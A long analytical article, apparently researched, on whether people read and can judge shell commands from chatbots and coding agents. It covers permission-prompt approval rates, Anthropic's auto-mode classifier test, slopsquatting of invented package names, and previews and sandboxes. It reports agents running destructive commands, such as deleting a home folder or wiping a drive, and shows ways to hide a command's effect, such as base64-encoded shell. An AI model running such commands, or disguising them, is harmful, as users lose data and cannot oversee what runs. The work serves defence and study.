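In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user before deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, and refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can read the whole command and run it in their own shell. For some operations that fail in the sandbox, Anthropic similarly suggests that the user run them in another terminal.

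This recreates the copy-and-paste loop for a single command, which runs outside the sandbox and without the classifier. Some of these commands are harmless, but the software misjudged them or can't support them. Others are among the most dangerous that an agent proposes, so the arrangement depends on human judgment where a mistake could do serious damage.

A defender of automatic checks could plausibly reply that a person who receives one such command a day will give it more thought than someone who receives forty in an hour. But someone who has left an agent alone all afternoon may know less about why the agent is trying to run the command.

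For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. Some of the customers featured in its promotion of auto mode already do. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each action himself. He weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare company, uses auto mode in every session but doesn't let it approve emails or Slack messages, because he dislikes having Claude act for him when he communicates with other people.

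## How often people read commands before running them

Nobody appears to have measured how often people read a chatbot's command before running it. The chatbot's maker can see the command and whatever the person pastes back, but not what the person does in between. The shell's history can list the commands that ran, but it doesn't show whether anyone read them first.

The closest evidence comes from related but different situations. Some researchers have studied people copying program code, rather than shell commands, from a chatbot. Others have studied how people respond to shell commands, but those commands came from a coding agent, in permission prompts that take one keypress to answer.

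### Copying code out of a chatbot

Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, came closest to a realistic test. They asked 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, to solve two programming problems with ChatGPT's help. For 13 of them, a malicious browser extension inserted two security flaws into the code, and ten missed both. The other eight used an account whose settings the researchers had changed so that ChatGPT itself wrote flawed code, and seven submitted both flaws.

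Only two of the 21 reported anything odd. One noticed that the ChatGPT page lacked a secure connection and submitted the flawed code anyway. The other saw unfamiliar text in the paste, assumed that a previous participant had left it on the clipboard, and submitted clean code.

Someone can read code and still miss a flaw in it, because a single wrong character can open a program to attack, while `rm -rf` is obvious to anyone who knows the command. But the participants had unlimited time, and few of them seem to have been suspicious of the code. Thirteen said they rarely or never considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious. Those who considered it more often tended to miss fewer flaws, though 21 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

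Defenders of the copy-and-paste loop hope that the effort of copying a command makes people read it. In *Do Not Copy/Paste*, Olatunji, Klein and Djire (2026) tested a stronger version of this idea in a pilot study with 18 people. Participants solved two Python exercises in a browser, with an AI assistant beside the code editor. The assistant gave one group ordinary code and the other group code containing invisible characters, which were meant to make it fail if participants pasted and ran it unchanged.

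Afterwards, participants rated their own behavior from 1 to 5. The group with ordinary code averaged 5.00 for copying directly and 1.00 for modifying the code on both exercises, so everyone in it must have chosen the ends of the scale. The group with the invisible characters reported less direct copying (3.83 and 3.17 on the two exercises) and rated their understanding of the code higher, at 4.50 and 4.00 compared with 3.00 and 2.00. One of them said that the copying problems "forced me to read and fully understand the code before executing it".

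This weakens the defenders' argument, because the first group also had to copy and paste, and they said they changed nothing. The second group read the code because it didn't work. People running shell commands may be more careful, since pasting a command may take a little more effort and a live server gives them more to lose than a Python exercise does.

Other research suggests that programmers are more careful. In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), only a minority of participants copied code without careful review. Many asked ChatGPT to explain security measures or used errors to refine its code. But their assignment was to make software secure, which was a strong hint to check the code.

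Eye tracking could show directly whether people look at a command, but researchers have so far used it to study code review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) studied developers reviewing code labeled as AI-written. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result: developers looked at this code for longer but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The reviewers also worked differently from how they said they would, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys on the subject, including the ones below.

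### How often chat users question an answer

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 ordinary Claude.ai chats from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. A model marked whether the user showed each of 11 behaviors. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations, identified missing context in 20.3%, and checked facts in 8.7%.

The shares were lower, at 13%, 15.8% and 5.5%, in the 1,209 conversations that produced code, a document or something similar. People gave more instructions in these conversations but challenged less of what came back. A conversation counted if the user raised a doubt even once, so users probably questioned a much smaller share of individual answers.

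However, the index counts only doubts people typed. Someone who reads the manual page for `rm`, lists a folder before deleting it, or thinks for a minute leaves no trace in the chat. Anthropic makes a similar point about people who test code outside the chat. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that chat users seldom argue with the model, but weak evidence about whether they read commands before running them.

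Users who built on earlier answers questioned the chatbot's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for users who took the first answer and moved on. People who paste back output are also building on earlier answers, but they can do this many times without questioning the commands they run, so the higher rate may not apply to them.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Research on permission prompts at least involves commands. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of all prompts. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve commands by reflex. Many may do so, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

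If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. It is therefore hard to tell from an approval rate whether someone reads the prompts.

Real users refused 3% of prompts, or 300 in 10,000. On the same assumption, at most ten of those could have been dangerous, so at least 290 of the refused commands were harmless. People presumably refused most of them because the agent was going about the job the wrong way. That fits what developers told Wu and colleagues about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, which 65% gave. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

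The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, since the true share of dangerous prompts is unknown. If one prompt in 20 were dangerous, users who approved 97% of prompts would approve at least two dangerous commands in every 100 prompts, because they would see five and refuse only three prompts in total. A 97% approval rate proves that users are approving dangerous commands only if more than 3% of prompts are dangerous.

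Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users have become less careful, but it could equally mean that newer models propose fewer commands anyone would want to refuse.

Anthropic also compares commands with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't say yes to everything the software shows them. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with, because it describes several steps in ordinary language, and sending it back is a normal way to ask for changes. A `df -h` halfway through a job gives them almost nothing to object to. This contrast would appear whether users read both plans and commands or read only the plans.

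### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Researchers can measure how many dangerous commands people stop only if they know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic arranged this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts.

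Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic check.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had rejected.

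| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a tester review every command in addition to the automatic check would have stopped six more commands than the check alone, 943 instead of 937. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because the commands that got past the software also looked less alarming to people. Six commands are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't support the common idea that human and automatic reviewers make up for each other's mistakes.

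Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. If the testers who click fastest also get through the most prompts, they would lower the later figure even if nobody grew tired.

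Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Most of them either didn't read the commands, read them and missed the danger, or saw the danger and didn't care. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The third possibility is a weakness of the design. The testers had no backups or customers to lose, and a person might reasonably approve almost anything on a machine that exists only for a study. They would probably have taken more care on their own computers. But they were also paid professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them, which gave them reasons to concentrate that a shopkeeper working at midnight may not have.

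Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. A catch rate should be read alongside that number, because someone who refuses every prompt catches every dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier had blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier internal test, so the classifier is unlikely to have reached 89% by refusing nearly everything.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. A different set of commands might well produce a different result. But testers would have to be more than six times as vigilant to match the check, and none of these problems seems likely to explain a gap that wide. The 13.6% figure is the best available measurement of how people handle dangerous prompts, but it is a poor estimate of what they do on their own machines.

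Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the users had agreed to such analysis. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% among auto mode sessions.

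This shows that serious mistakes get past people in practice as well as in tests. It is weaker evidence that people are worse than the check at catching them, because users chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, for example, switches out of auto mode for production work, so his riskiest sessions would count as manual however carefully he reads the commands.

### What developers say about their own habits

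Surveys reach people doing their own work, but they depend on what those people say about themselves. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often do so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected services. The share for destructive or privileged commands, such as `sudo rm -rf`, fell between those two figures.

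Developers who review code carefully were hardly more careful with commands. Of those who thoroughly review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a reviewer can inspect a finished code change but has to predict what a command will do. In line with this, developers who compare the code before and after each change were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

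Developers who knew about the dangers tended to be less careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because the heaviest users probably hear the most horror stories and also face the most prompts. Ryu and colleagues saw the reverse among their 21 participants, and neither study can show causation. Still, hearing about accidents doesn't seem to be enough to make people read what they approve.

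Approving a command without close review isn't always careless. A developer may have seen the command many times or be working on a disposable copy. The survey also had no question about allow-rules, which let some commands run without a prompt.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, a quarter said they concentrate on the command or title, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers, so the groups overlap.

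A third of participants also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that approving each request would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said "I'm not going to read anything" when there are three hours left before a deadline.

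About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This would be sensible, because someone who glances at each command and stops only at the alarming ones could approve 97% of prompts and still be an effective safeguard.

Anthropic's experiment casts doubt on whether skimming works as well as people think. Its testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which even a skimming reader should have caught. The testers and the respondents were different people in different settings, so the gap between the testers' 13.6% rejection rate and the respondents' 47.7% doesn't measure self-deception. But the respondents had good reason to present themselves as careful, and most people who volunteer for a study of permissions probably care about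 the subject.

### When the prompt is in plain language

People can do considerably better than Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and getting to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, like reading private messages or publicly posting that the user was traveling.

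One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. On average, they took 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Approval rates varied widely by action. About 21% of people approved the public post and 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, but 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. People may not have seen the call as a mistake, even though nobody had asked for it.

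Yan's participants blocked overreach more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, probably for several reasons. Yan described every action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved, so participants didn't have to know what `-rf` does. They made only 18 decisions, and seven of the 18 proposed actions were bad, so anyone paying attention would soon learn to expect trouble. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, and people who hardly ever find anything wrong have little reason to keep checking.

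Yan's results also show how much an approval rate depends on what people see. The 34 participants approved about 73% of all actions, far below 97%, mostly because the assistant misbehaved so often.

Results from the other two groups don't suggest that fewer prompts make people more careful. In one group, a model approved the safer actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. These participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the 40% in the group that saw every prompt. In the other group, participants wrote their own rules in advance, then received about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them.

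The last figure is hard to interpret, because people saw an action only if they had chosen to decide such cases individually. The drop from 18 prompts to 10 is also small, given that a single programming task can produce dozens. But showing fewer prompts did not, by itself, make participants in this experiment more vigilant.

### What carries over to pasting

None of these experiments included a dangerous shell command in a chatbot's reply, so any estimate of how often people read commands before pasting them has to be adjusted from results on prompts or code. Some differences between those settings and copying from a chatbot favor the person who pastes.

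The most obvious difference is the number of commands. A repair may take four commands or forty, while Anthropic says prompts can require hundreds of decisions a day. Someone who pastes commands is therefore more like a tester at the start of a session than one who had already answered 50 prompts. That helps only modestly, since testers at the start of a session still missed most of the dangerous commands.

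The person is also more involved in the job. A permission prompt often interrupts someone who has turned to other work, but a person running the commands by hand has just copied the last output and probably has some idea of what the next command is for. They are also usually working on a machine they care about, unlike Anthropic's testers.

A chatbot can also describe the command in plain language. Yan's participants show that people without technical training can often recognize an unwanted action from such a description. Reading "This permanently deletes last year's backups" would stop many people who would otherwise paste `sudo rm -rf /srv/backups/2025` without thinking. But chatbots seldom offer a description unasked, as The Eclectic Light Company noted. The description may also mislead. If a model has wrongly classified the backups as obsolete, it may well describe the deletion as clearing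 out old files.

Trust discourages people from reading a chatbot's commands. Unlike an agent's permission prompt, which is for an action the agent chose, a chatbot's command answers the person's own question, often after an hour of looking at a broken website. People are seldom suspicious of help they have just requested. In Anthropic's sample of chats, most users never visibly challenged the answer. People who know a lot about computers might read the command anyway, but they are also the most likely to have switched to an agent.

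The loop also has no step that prompts the person to stop. A permission prompt is a poor safeguard if people click through it, but it does show them an option to reject the command. A chat window has a button for copying the command but none for refusing it. A person can decide to run a command as soon as it appears, and after that they only have to copy and paste.

Some shells run pasted commands of several lines without waiting for the user to press Enter, which removes the last chance to read them first. Terminal users in *some terminal frustrations* (2025) complained that this happens "in a terrifying way". Many newer shells do wait, but someone following a chatbot's instructions on an old server may not find out whether theirs does until the commands have run.

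Whether people read a command also depends on why they are pasting it. Of the people Salerno and colleagues questioned, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root or `sudo` access. One interviewee asks an agent to justify a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally. People like these run commands by hand as a deliberate precaution, so they probably read them. Someone who pastes commands because a chatbot is the only help available hasn't chosen to do so as a precaution.

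These differences make it impossible to estimate how often people read the commands they paste, but it would be surprising if they read nearly all of them closely. Developers admit to skimming prompts, paid testers missed most of the dangerous ones even when fresh, and students with security training handed in altered code without noticing. There are only plausible reasons to think pasting might lead to closer reading, and the one small experiment that included ordinary copying found no sign that it made people stop and look.

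This could easily be tested. A browser extension like the one Ryu and colleagues built could replace one command in a chatbot's reply with a harmless imitation of a dangerous one on study volunteers' computers. Counting how many volunteers ran it would give the first measure of how often people catch a dangerous command before pasting it into the shell.

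## Whether a person who reads a command can judge it

To judge a command they have read, a person needs to know what its words mean, what it will do on their particular machine, and whether the advice behind it is right. They can know any one of these without knowing the others.

Anyone who has learned a little Linux can read `sudo rm -rf /srv/backups/2025`, the command that the chatbot suggested for the shop's full disk, but they could still be wrong about what it would erase on this server. Linux shows an attached disk as an ordinary folder, and somebody may have attached a second disk, with another copy of the orders, inside `/srv/backups/2025`. The `du` command that measured the folder had an `-x` option, which makes it skip other disks, so the 19 gigabytes it reported would leave out the second copy. `rm -rf` doesn't skip other disks unless the user adds an option for that, so it would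 erase both copies.

Even a reader who predicts the effect exactly may be wrong to run the command, because the decision can depend on facts the command doesn't show. The accountant may still need last year's orders. Or a faulty program may be filling the disk by writing errors to a log all day, in which case the disk will fill up again after the shop deletes the backups.

### Commands that do not show what they do

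As with `python3 setup.py`, even an expert can't tell what `npm run analyze` will run just by reading it. npm is a tool for installing and running JavaScript software, and this command runs whatever the project's settings file lists under "analyze". To judge the command, the reader has to open that file and any other file the listed command runs.

Many programs have a one-line install command that downloads a script from a web address with `curl` and runs it immediately with `| bash`. A person reading the command sees the script's address but not its contents. They can download the script separately and read it first, but the owner of the address can change the script later.

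A command can also contain encoded text. `echo bHM= | base64 -d | sh` lists the files in a folder, because "bHM=" is `ls` written in an encoding called base64. A command that deletes files would look equally meaningless in this encoding. A reader can leave off the final `| sh` to display the hidden command instead of running it.

A person may miss a harmful command in a long chained line, even though all of it is visible. `ls;rm -rf /etc` lists some files and then, if run as root, deletes the folder that holds most of the system's settings. *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, by Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, points out that an earlier automatic test of model-written commands would have given this line a perfect score, because the test checked the list of files and monitored only a few folders for changes, not including `/etc`.

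### Package names that models invent

Programmers install much of their software as packages, which commands such as `pip install` and `npm install` download from public registries. Almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name. Models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and an attacker who notices can register the name and fill the package with malware. This is called slopsquatting. A suggested command that used to fail will then install the malware, even though its text hasn't changed.

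In the latest measurements, Churilov (2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*) gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist when the model suggested them, and 2.2–3.4% of answers included at least one such package.

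Invented package names are hard to spot. All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of them differ from a real package's name by one character. Finding a name in the registry doesn't show that it's the right package either. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names invented by small models that run on a user's own computer already existed in the Python registry, as lookalikes or low-quality packages that someone had published to occupy the name. The reader therefore has to check who publishes a package, and preferably find its name in the documentation of the software they want.

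The same problem affects the addresses of code repositories, where programmers publish their projects. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models invented the owner's name for 92% of recent trending repositories.

There is some evidence that people install these packages. In 2024, the researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept suggesting. Aikido, a security company, says the package got more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the incorrect install command into the public instructions for one of its projects, so at least one wrong suggestion got past the people responsible for checking it.

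A case from January 2026 involves agents more than people. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering react-codeshift, an invented package name that had spread to 237 repositories through copied instruction files for agents. After an initial burst of downloads by automatic scanners, the empty package got one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

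Download counts can't show who or what downloaded a package. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) reports about 233 weekly downloads of unused-imports, a malicious package whose name models confuse with a legitimate one, even after npm put it under a security hold. Some of those downloads may come from people pasting a chatbot's command, and others from scanners or automated builds.

The command `npx` downloads a package and runs it in one step. It asks for confirmation before installing something new, but Eriksen notes in *npx Confusion* that the prompt shows only the package's name and version, which don't reveal whether the package is malware.

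For now, someone who pastes an invented name will usually get an error message. Only 25 of the 2,282 nonexistent names in Churilov's data had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### A game of approving commands

In a 2026 browser game, players supervised an imaginary coding agent and approved or denied its commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs, with a mean accuracy of 66.3%. The game's creator describes this as missing one threat in three.

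Players missed 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`. They missed 35.0% of commands that read credentials or similar files, such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the keys to an Amazon cloud account. `cat` only displays a file, so the command looks harmless to anyone who doesn't think about what the file contains.

The threat that players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. The script behind it sent data to an outside server, and the game displayed the script's contents in the agent's history just above the prompt. The game had three scripts of this kind, and players approved them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code.

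Players also blocked many safe commands, as the table shows.

| Command | What it did in the game | How often players got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `npm run analyze` | Ran a script that also sent data to an outside server | 64.7% approved it |
| `npm config set registry` | Made npm download packages from a company's internal server | 59% blocked it |
| `npm run setup` | Ran a script with harmful contents | 48.0% approved it |
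| `rm -rf dist/` | Cleared a folder of generated files | 45% blocked it |
| `npm run deploy` | Ran a script with harmful contents | 44.9% approved it |
| `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` | Stopped the program using port 3000 | 43% blocked it |

Players approved the script that leaked data more often (64.7%) than the harmless `rm -rf dist/` (55%). Many seem to have judged commands by how alarming the commands looked. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

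The game was harder than real work in some ways. Players were under time pressure, and a mistake froze the game for a few seconds. They also didn't own the imaginary machine, so they couldn't know whether the company had an internal package server, though a real employee probably would. It was easier in that players were warned to expect threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, so they had good reason to be suspicious.

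That probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's testers, who had no such warning and caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Most people can apparently recognize `rm -rf /` when they are looking for dangerous commands. The credential files and scripts are a greater problem for defenders of the copy-and-paste loop, because many players missed those even while looking.

Players split almost evenly over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a user's shell settings, with 45.9% approving it. Some developers keep secret keys in that file and others don't, so a person can't judge the command correctly without knowing whose computer it will run on.

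### How often models' commands are right

A careful reader matters less if the model is nearly always right, and current models make few mistakes with single commands. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 56 tasks, most of which involved quotation marks, dollar signs and other characters that the shell treats specially. One task was to write a file containing the word "date" between backticks, which the shell would normally run as a command. The six frontier models in the main comparison got 91–100% of the tasks right.

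But many of these commands failed when a second shell also had to interpret them, as when someone sends a command from a laptop to a server inside double quotes (`ssh server "..."`). The laptop's shell interprets the line first and may change it. Across eight models, 415 commands worked when run directly, but only 123 of those still worked inside the quotes.

Someone who wraps a correct command in `ssh` and quotes can break it without changing a character of the command itself. Logging in to the server and pasting the command there avoids this problem. Telling a strong model how the command will run also helps. With that information, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate inside the quotes rose from 30% to 91%, but only 55% of those commands worked when run directly.

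Commands can also fail silently. In Li and colleagues' tests, between 23% and 47% of failing runs reported success, so a person might have no error to paste back into the chat. ShellCheck, a program that scans shell commands for common mistakes, flagged only about a third of the commands that failed solely because of the second shell.

*BashCoder-R1* (2026) introduced *BashBench*, a set of tests that includes 773 single-line commands. Several models scored 93.01%, the highest score possible in practice, because 54 of the tests failed whatever the model did. The tests look lenient, though, since one small model passed 89.9% of them when only 84.2% of its commands were valid Bash, the language of the most common Linux shell. The checking tool ShellCheck also flagged 31% of the valid commands from DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest of the existing models tested. Some of its warnings are about style,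 but others are about mistakes such as missing quotes, which can make a command go wrong when a filename contains a space.

People who run a small model on their own computer are likely to get more errors. In February 2026, Jacobs and colleagues tested 22 such models on simple tasks. Each model had three turns and received the output of its commands, much as in the copy-and-paste loop. The best model solved 82% of the tasks.

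Longer jobs are also harder. According to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the best model completed 87.6% of a set of difficult terminal tasks as of October 1, 2026. The best score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer and harder version, was about 34% when it came out.

Even researchers who can run a command have trouble judging whether it is correct. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) found errors in earlier test data and built a new method for deciding whether two commands do the same thing. The method runs both commands and has a model compare the output, but it is only about 95% reliable.

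In all these tests, somebody has already chosen the task. A model told to delete `/srv/backups/2025` would pass by deleting it, and would lose no points even if the accountant needed the files. High scores are therefore a good reason to expect the command to do what the chatbot describes, but a weaker reason to think it is the right thing to do.

### What expertise adds

No published experiment appears to have compared novices' and experts' decisions about the same shell commands. Experts must find the wording of commands easier to understand. For example, a developer who often restarts crashed programs would know that `kill` stops a program, and so would have no reason to block `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)`.

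Knowing shell commands helps less with facts about the machine. A Linux consultant who had never seen the shop's server would understand at once that `rm -rf` deletes files, but would know nothing about the accountant. The shop's owner might know about the accountant without understanding the command.

The nearest evidence on experts is in *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026), which reports interviews with seven people who had between one and 20 years of experience writing shell scripts. Most still had trouble remembering how to do things, and several had suffered disasters. One described being "extremely paranoid" after seeing files disappear. They protected themselves with trial runs and backups. Seven people can't represent all experts, but this group didn't rely on reading alone, which suggests that part of expertise is knowing when to test a command.

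### Explanations, dry runs and previews

The easiest way to get help with a command is to ask the chatbot to explain it. Models are better at describing what a command does than how it might fail. For *BashCoder-R1*, six experienced practitioners rated DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning on 100 tasks. They rated it good or excellent for clarity in 80 cases and for describing the command's function in 69, but for covering possible failures in only 51. The paper promotes a rival model, though the reviewers didn't know which model wrote what. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote its reasoning before the command, so an explanation that a user requests afterwards might be better.

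An explanation also can't include facts the chatbot doesn't have. Unless the person pastes in the contents of `setup.py`, the chatbot's explanation of what the script does is only a guess. It may be more useful to ask what the command assumes. If the chatbot answers that deleting the backups assumes another copy exists, the person can check whether it does.

A second model might notice the first one's mistake, but models often make the same mistakes. The 104 names that all five models Churilov tested had invented accounted for about 42% of all the invented packages they mentioned. A model might still reject such a name when someone asks about it directly, which Churilov didn't test. The website explainshell avoids invention by matching each part of a command to its manual page. It can explain `-rf`, but it has no information about what is in the folder.

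A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Three of the seven people Horowitz and Heer interviewed put `echo` in front of risky commands, which makes the shell print the command instead of running it. This is useful when the command contains a variable or a wildcard such as `*.txt`, because the shell fills in the actual names before printing. For the shop's deletion, `echo` would only print the same line.

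`echo` can also give false confidence. In a chained line it affects only the first command, so `echo rm a.txt; rm b.txt` still deletes b.txt. Some programs have their own dry-run option, which is safer. For example, the copying program `rsync` can list the files it would change, but `rm` has no such option.

A preview goes further by running the command on a simulated copy of the files. On Linux, a program called `try` does this, then lists the files the command changed and offers to apply the changes to the real files. The shop's administrator would see that many order files were about to disappear, and might also notice the second disk. This could work well for someone who can't read shell commands but recognizes the names of their own files.

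Each time the user saves a script, Horowitz and Heer's prototype, ShellVis, runs it in a simulated file system and displays the output and changed files beside each command. In their example, a user wants to sort photos into folders by year but forgets to create the folders. The script then renames a photo "2022", and the next photo from that year overwrites it. The commands look reasonable, but the preview shows a photo disappearing while the real photos remain safe.

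All seven participants gave ShellVis's simulated file system and line-by-line feedback the highest rating for helpfulness. These ratings are weak evidence that ShellVis prevents mistakes, because the study had no comparison group and the researchers chose tasks that suited the tool. They also didn't let participants use chatbots, though one task started from faulty code of the kind a chatbot might write. The code was meant to delete certain users' folders but could go wrong if the list of names contained a blank line.

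The ShellVis prototype isn't ready to protect anyone's files. It runs on macOS, where the researchers couldn't completely separate the simulation from the real disk, so a command that gives a file's full path, starting from `/`, reaches the real file. A deletion written like the shop's, with the full path `/srv/backups/2025`, would have destroyed the real folder during the preview. It also doesn't block network connections, so a script that sends keys to a stranger would really send them.

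Better previews might also encourage people to take more risks. One participant expected to use language models more with ShellVis "because mistakes won't be costly". That makes sense if the preview covers everything the command can do, but no preview can show how an outside server will respond to a request.

Gyawali and Kallas (2025) argue in *NaSh* that a shell built around a language model should help people recover from the model's mistakes. Being able to recover would still help when a command does exactly what the preview showed and the person learns only later that it was a bad idea.

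## What limits the damage when a bad command runs

Even a careful reader will sometimes run a bad command. The damage depends on what the command can reach and whether the person can get the data back.

### One stray space in three arrangements

In the disk example, one stray space made the command delete every year's backups. In `sudo rm -rf /srv/backups/ 2025`, `rm` gets two things to delete, the entire backup folder and something called "2025" in the person's current folder. Nothing by that name exists there, but `-f` suppresses the error message, so the person sees no sign of the mistake.

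A small error in a command can delete far more than intended. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that should have cleared temporary Python folders but erased a user's whole drive because of a misplaced backslash. In one case in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell treats that character as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder instead.

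In the copy-and-paste loop, nothing limits the damage from a bad command. A pasted command runs with all the privileges of the person's account, normally without a sandbox, and here `sudo` extends those privileges to the whole server. Recovery programs can sometimes retrieve deleted files, but a busy server soon overwrites them.

The shop may take weeks to notice the missing files, because the site is working again. The best early clue is the final `df -h`, which should show the disk about half empty. If the disk is three-quarters empty, the command deleted too much. The model may catch the mistake when this output is pasted into the chat, but the files will already be gone.

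An agent that asks for permission before running commands does the same damage if the person approves the command and the account can use `sudo` without a password, as on many rented servers. If `sudo` needs a password, the agent usually can't supply one and may ask the person to run the command by hand. If the agent runs in a sandbox without access to the backups, the command fails with an error.

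| | Copy-and-paste loop | Agent with permission prompts | Sandboxed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the deletion can reach | The whole server, because of `sudo` | The same, if `sudo` needs no password | Only folders inside the sandbox's limits |
| Whether the shop can undo it | Only from a copy stored elsewhere | Only from a copy stored elsewhere | Nothing to undo if the backups are outside the limits; otherwise as for the other two |
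| How soon anyone notices | When someone checks the disk closely or needs a backup | The same, unless the agent checks its own work | At once, if the command fails |
| What record remains | The command, under the person's account; the advice only in the chat | The agent's session log, with the request and the command | The agent's session log, with the error if the command failed |

Bash saves each person's commands to a history file in their account, by default without the times. `sudo` keeps its own log of who ran what and when. When an administrator pastes in a command from a chatbot, both records show it as the administrator's. The chatbot's part is recorded only in the chat, which is stored on another company's servers, and the administrator can delete it.

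An agent's session log normally keeps the user's request, the model's command and the output together, so an investigator can see where the command came from. The server's logs are less helpful because they list the account that started the agent.

### People who carried out AI advice

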